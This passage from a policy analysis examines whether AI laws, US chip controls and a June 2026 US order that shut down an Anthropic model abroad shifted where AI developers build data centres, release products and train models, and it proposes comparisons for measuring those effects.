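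Data centre construction depends mainly on whether developers can soon get a great deal of electricity and enough money to build at a very large scale, rather than on how governments classify and oversee models. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. The gap in capital is at least as wide. Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 raised $81 billion, according to KTVU, about 40 times the €1.7 billion that Mistral, the leading French developer, raised in September 2025.

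Within the United States, too, land, power and speed of construction explain the choice of sites better than state AI laws do. OpenAI, xAI and Meta put large computing sites in Texas, Tennessee and Louisiana, which is consistent with developers avoiding states with strict AI laws. But in November 2025 Anthropic chose New York as well as Texas for a $50 billion building programme, while New York's frontier-safety bill was awaiting the governor's signature. The state laws apply to the developer and its models, so training in another state would not remove the duties.

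American chip controls affect where computing is done because they depend on where the chips are. They gave Moonshot and Alibaba a reason to rent advanced chips in data centres outside China, at least until the remote-access rule of November 2026. This is much better evidence of relocation than any American company's threat to move, since the two developers bore the cost and inconvenience of moving their work.

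### The June shutdown abroad

Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the June order made it switch the model off, and its older models stayed available. Most customers lost an upgrade rather than a service they had used for months, though some, such as Legion LegalTech, had already committed to it. For others, the lasting damage may be to confidence. A European hospital choosing software for ten years now has to consider that an American official could end its access in an afternoon.

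Foreign users had no way around the order. An Anthropic engineer from India, for example, could not have regained access by moving from San Francisco to London. If such orders became common, companies would have an incentive to recruit citizens and green-card holders, whom the order did not cover. One 18-day episode is too short to have a visible effect on where people choose to work.

At first, the order treated allies no better than rivals. It made no exception for British or Canadian officials, and the organisations that Commerce approved on 26 June were American, according to Semafor. Partners abroad probably waited another four days. The harm to allied governments' own testing was limited, since the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 in July.

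Allied governments said little publicly about how they would protect themselves. The European Commission has continued to deal directly with American developers, through information requests and talks about access.

The push for European models began well before June 2026. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. That September the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led the investment in Mistral, and in November France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to run essential technology without depending on foreign companies. The June order gave supporters of these plans a concrete example of the danger of such dependence. To show that it had a larger effect, one would need to find budgets or purchasing decisions that changed after 12 June because of it.

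European models would protect users against an American order to switch off a hosted service, but they would still depend on American chips, which Washington also controls. Downloaded weights offer similar protection immediately, whatever country they come from, so the order may have helped Chinese open-weight models as much as European ones.

### What a sound test would compare

To find the effect of a rule, one has to estimate what developers would have done without it. Each of the four decisions needs its own comparison:

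| Decision | Useful comparison | Other causes to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Planned and actual start dates, recorded with an outside evaluator beforehand | Chip shortages, security incidents, rivals' pauses |
| Internal use | Time from the end of training to full staff access, before and after a legal duty | Quality of the model, voluntary safety reviews |
| Release | Launch dates of the same product in several countries | Privacy and competition law, translation |
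| Staff and data centres | Sites that companies considered and chose, with costs for each | Electricity, land, tax, capital |

Release dates offer the best prospects for measuring the EU AI Act's effect, because they are public. Suppose the average delay between a new AI product's US release and its EU release was 30 days before August 2025 and 45 days in the following year, while the UK's delay grew from ten days to 20. The EU's delay would have grown by five days more than the UK's. Since the UK has similar privacy law but no AI Act, the Act might account for those five days. A researcher would also have to exclude companies subject to the Digital Markets Act and include both products that launched on time and those that never arrived.

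The June order is harder to study this way. Comparing foreign spending on Claude and on OpenAI's models before and after 12 June would understate how many customers wanted to leave Claude, because from 26 June OpenAI's newest model was itself limited to approved partners, so customers had less to switch to. Comparing older models from both companies, or sales in the months after July, would give a less distorted result.

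Training is the hardest case, partly because there is no agreed measure of pace. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. An evaluator with access to several companies could run the same private text through all their models and record each planned training date before anyone had a reason to change it.
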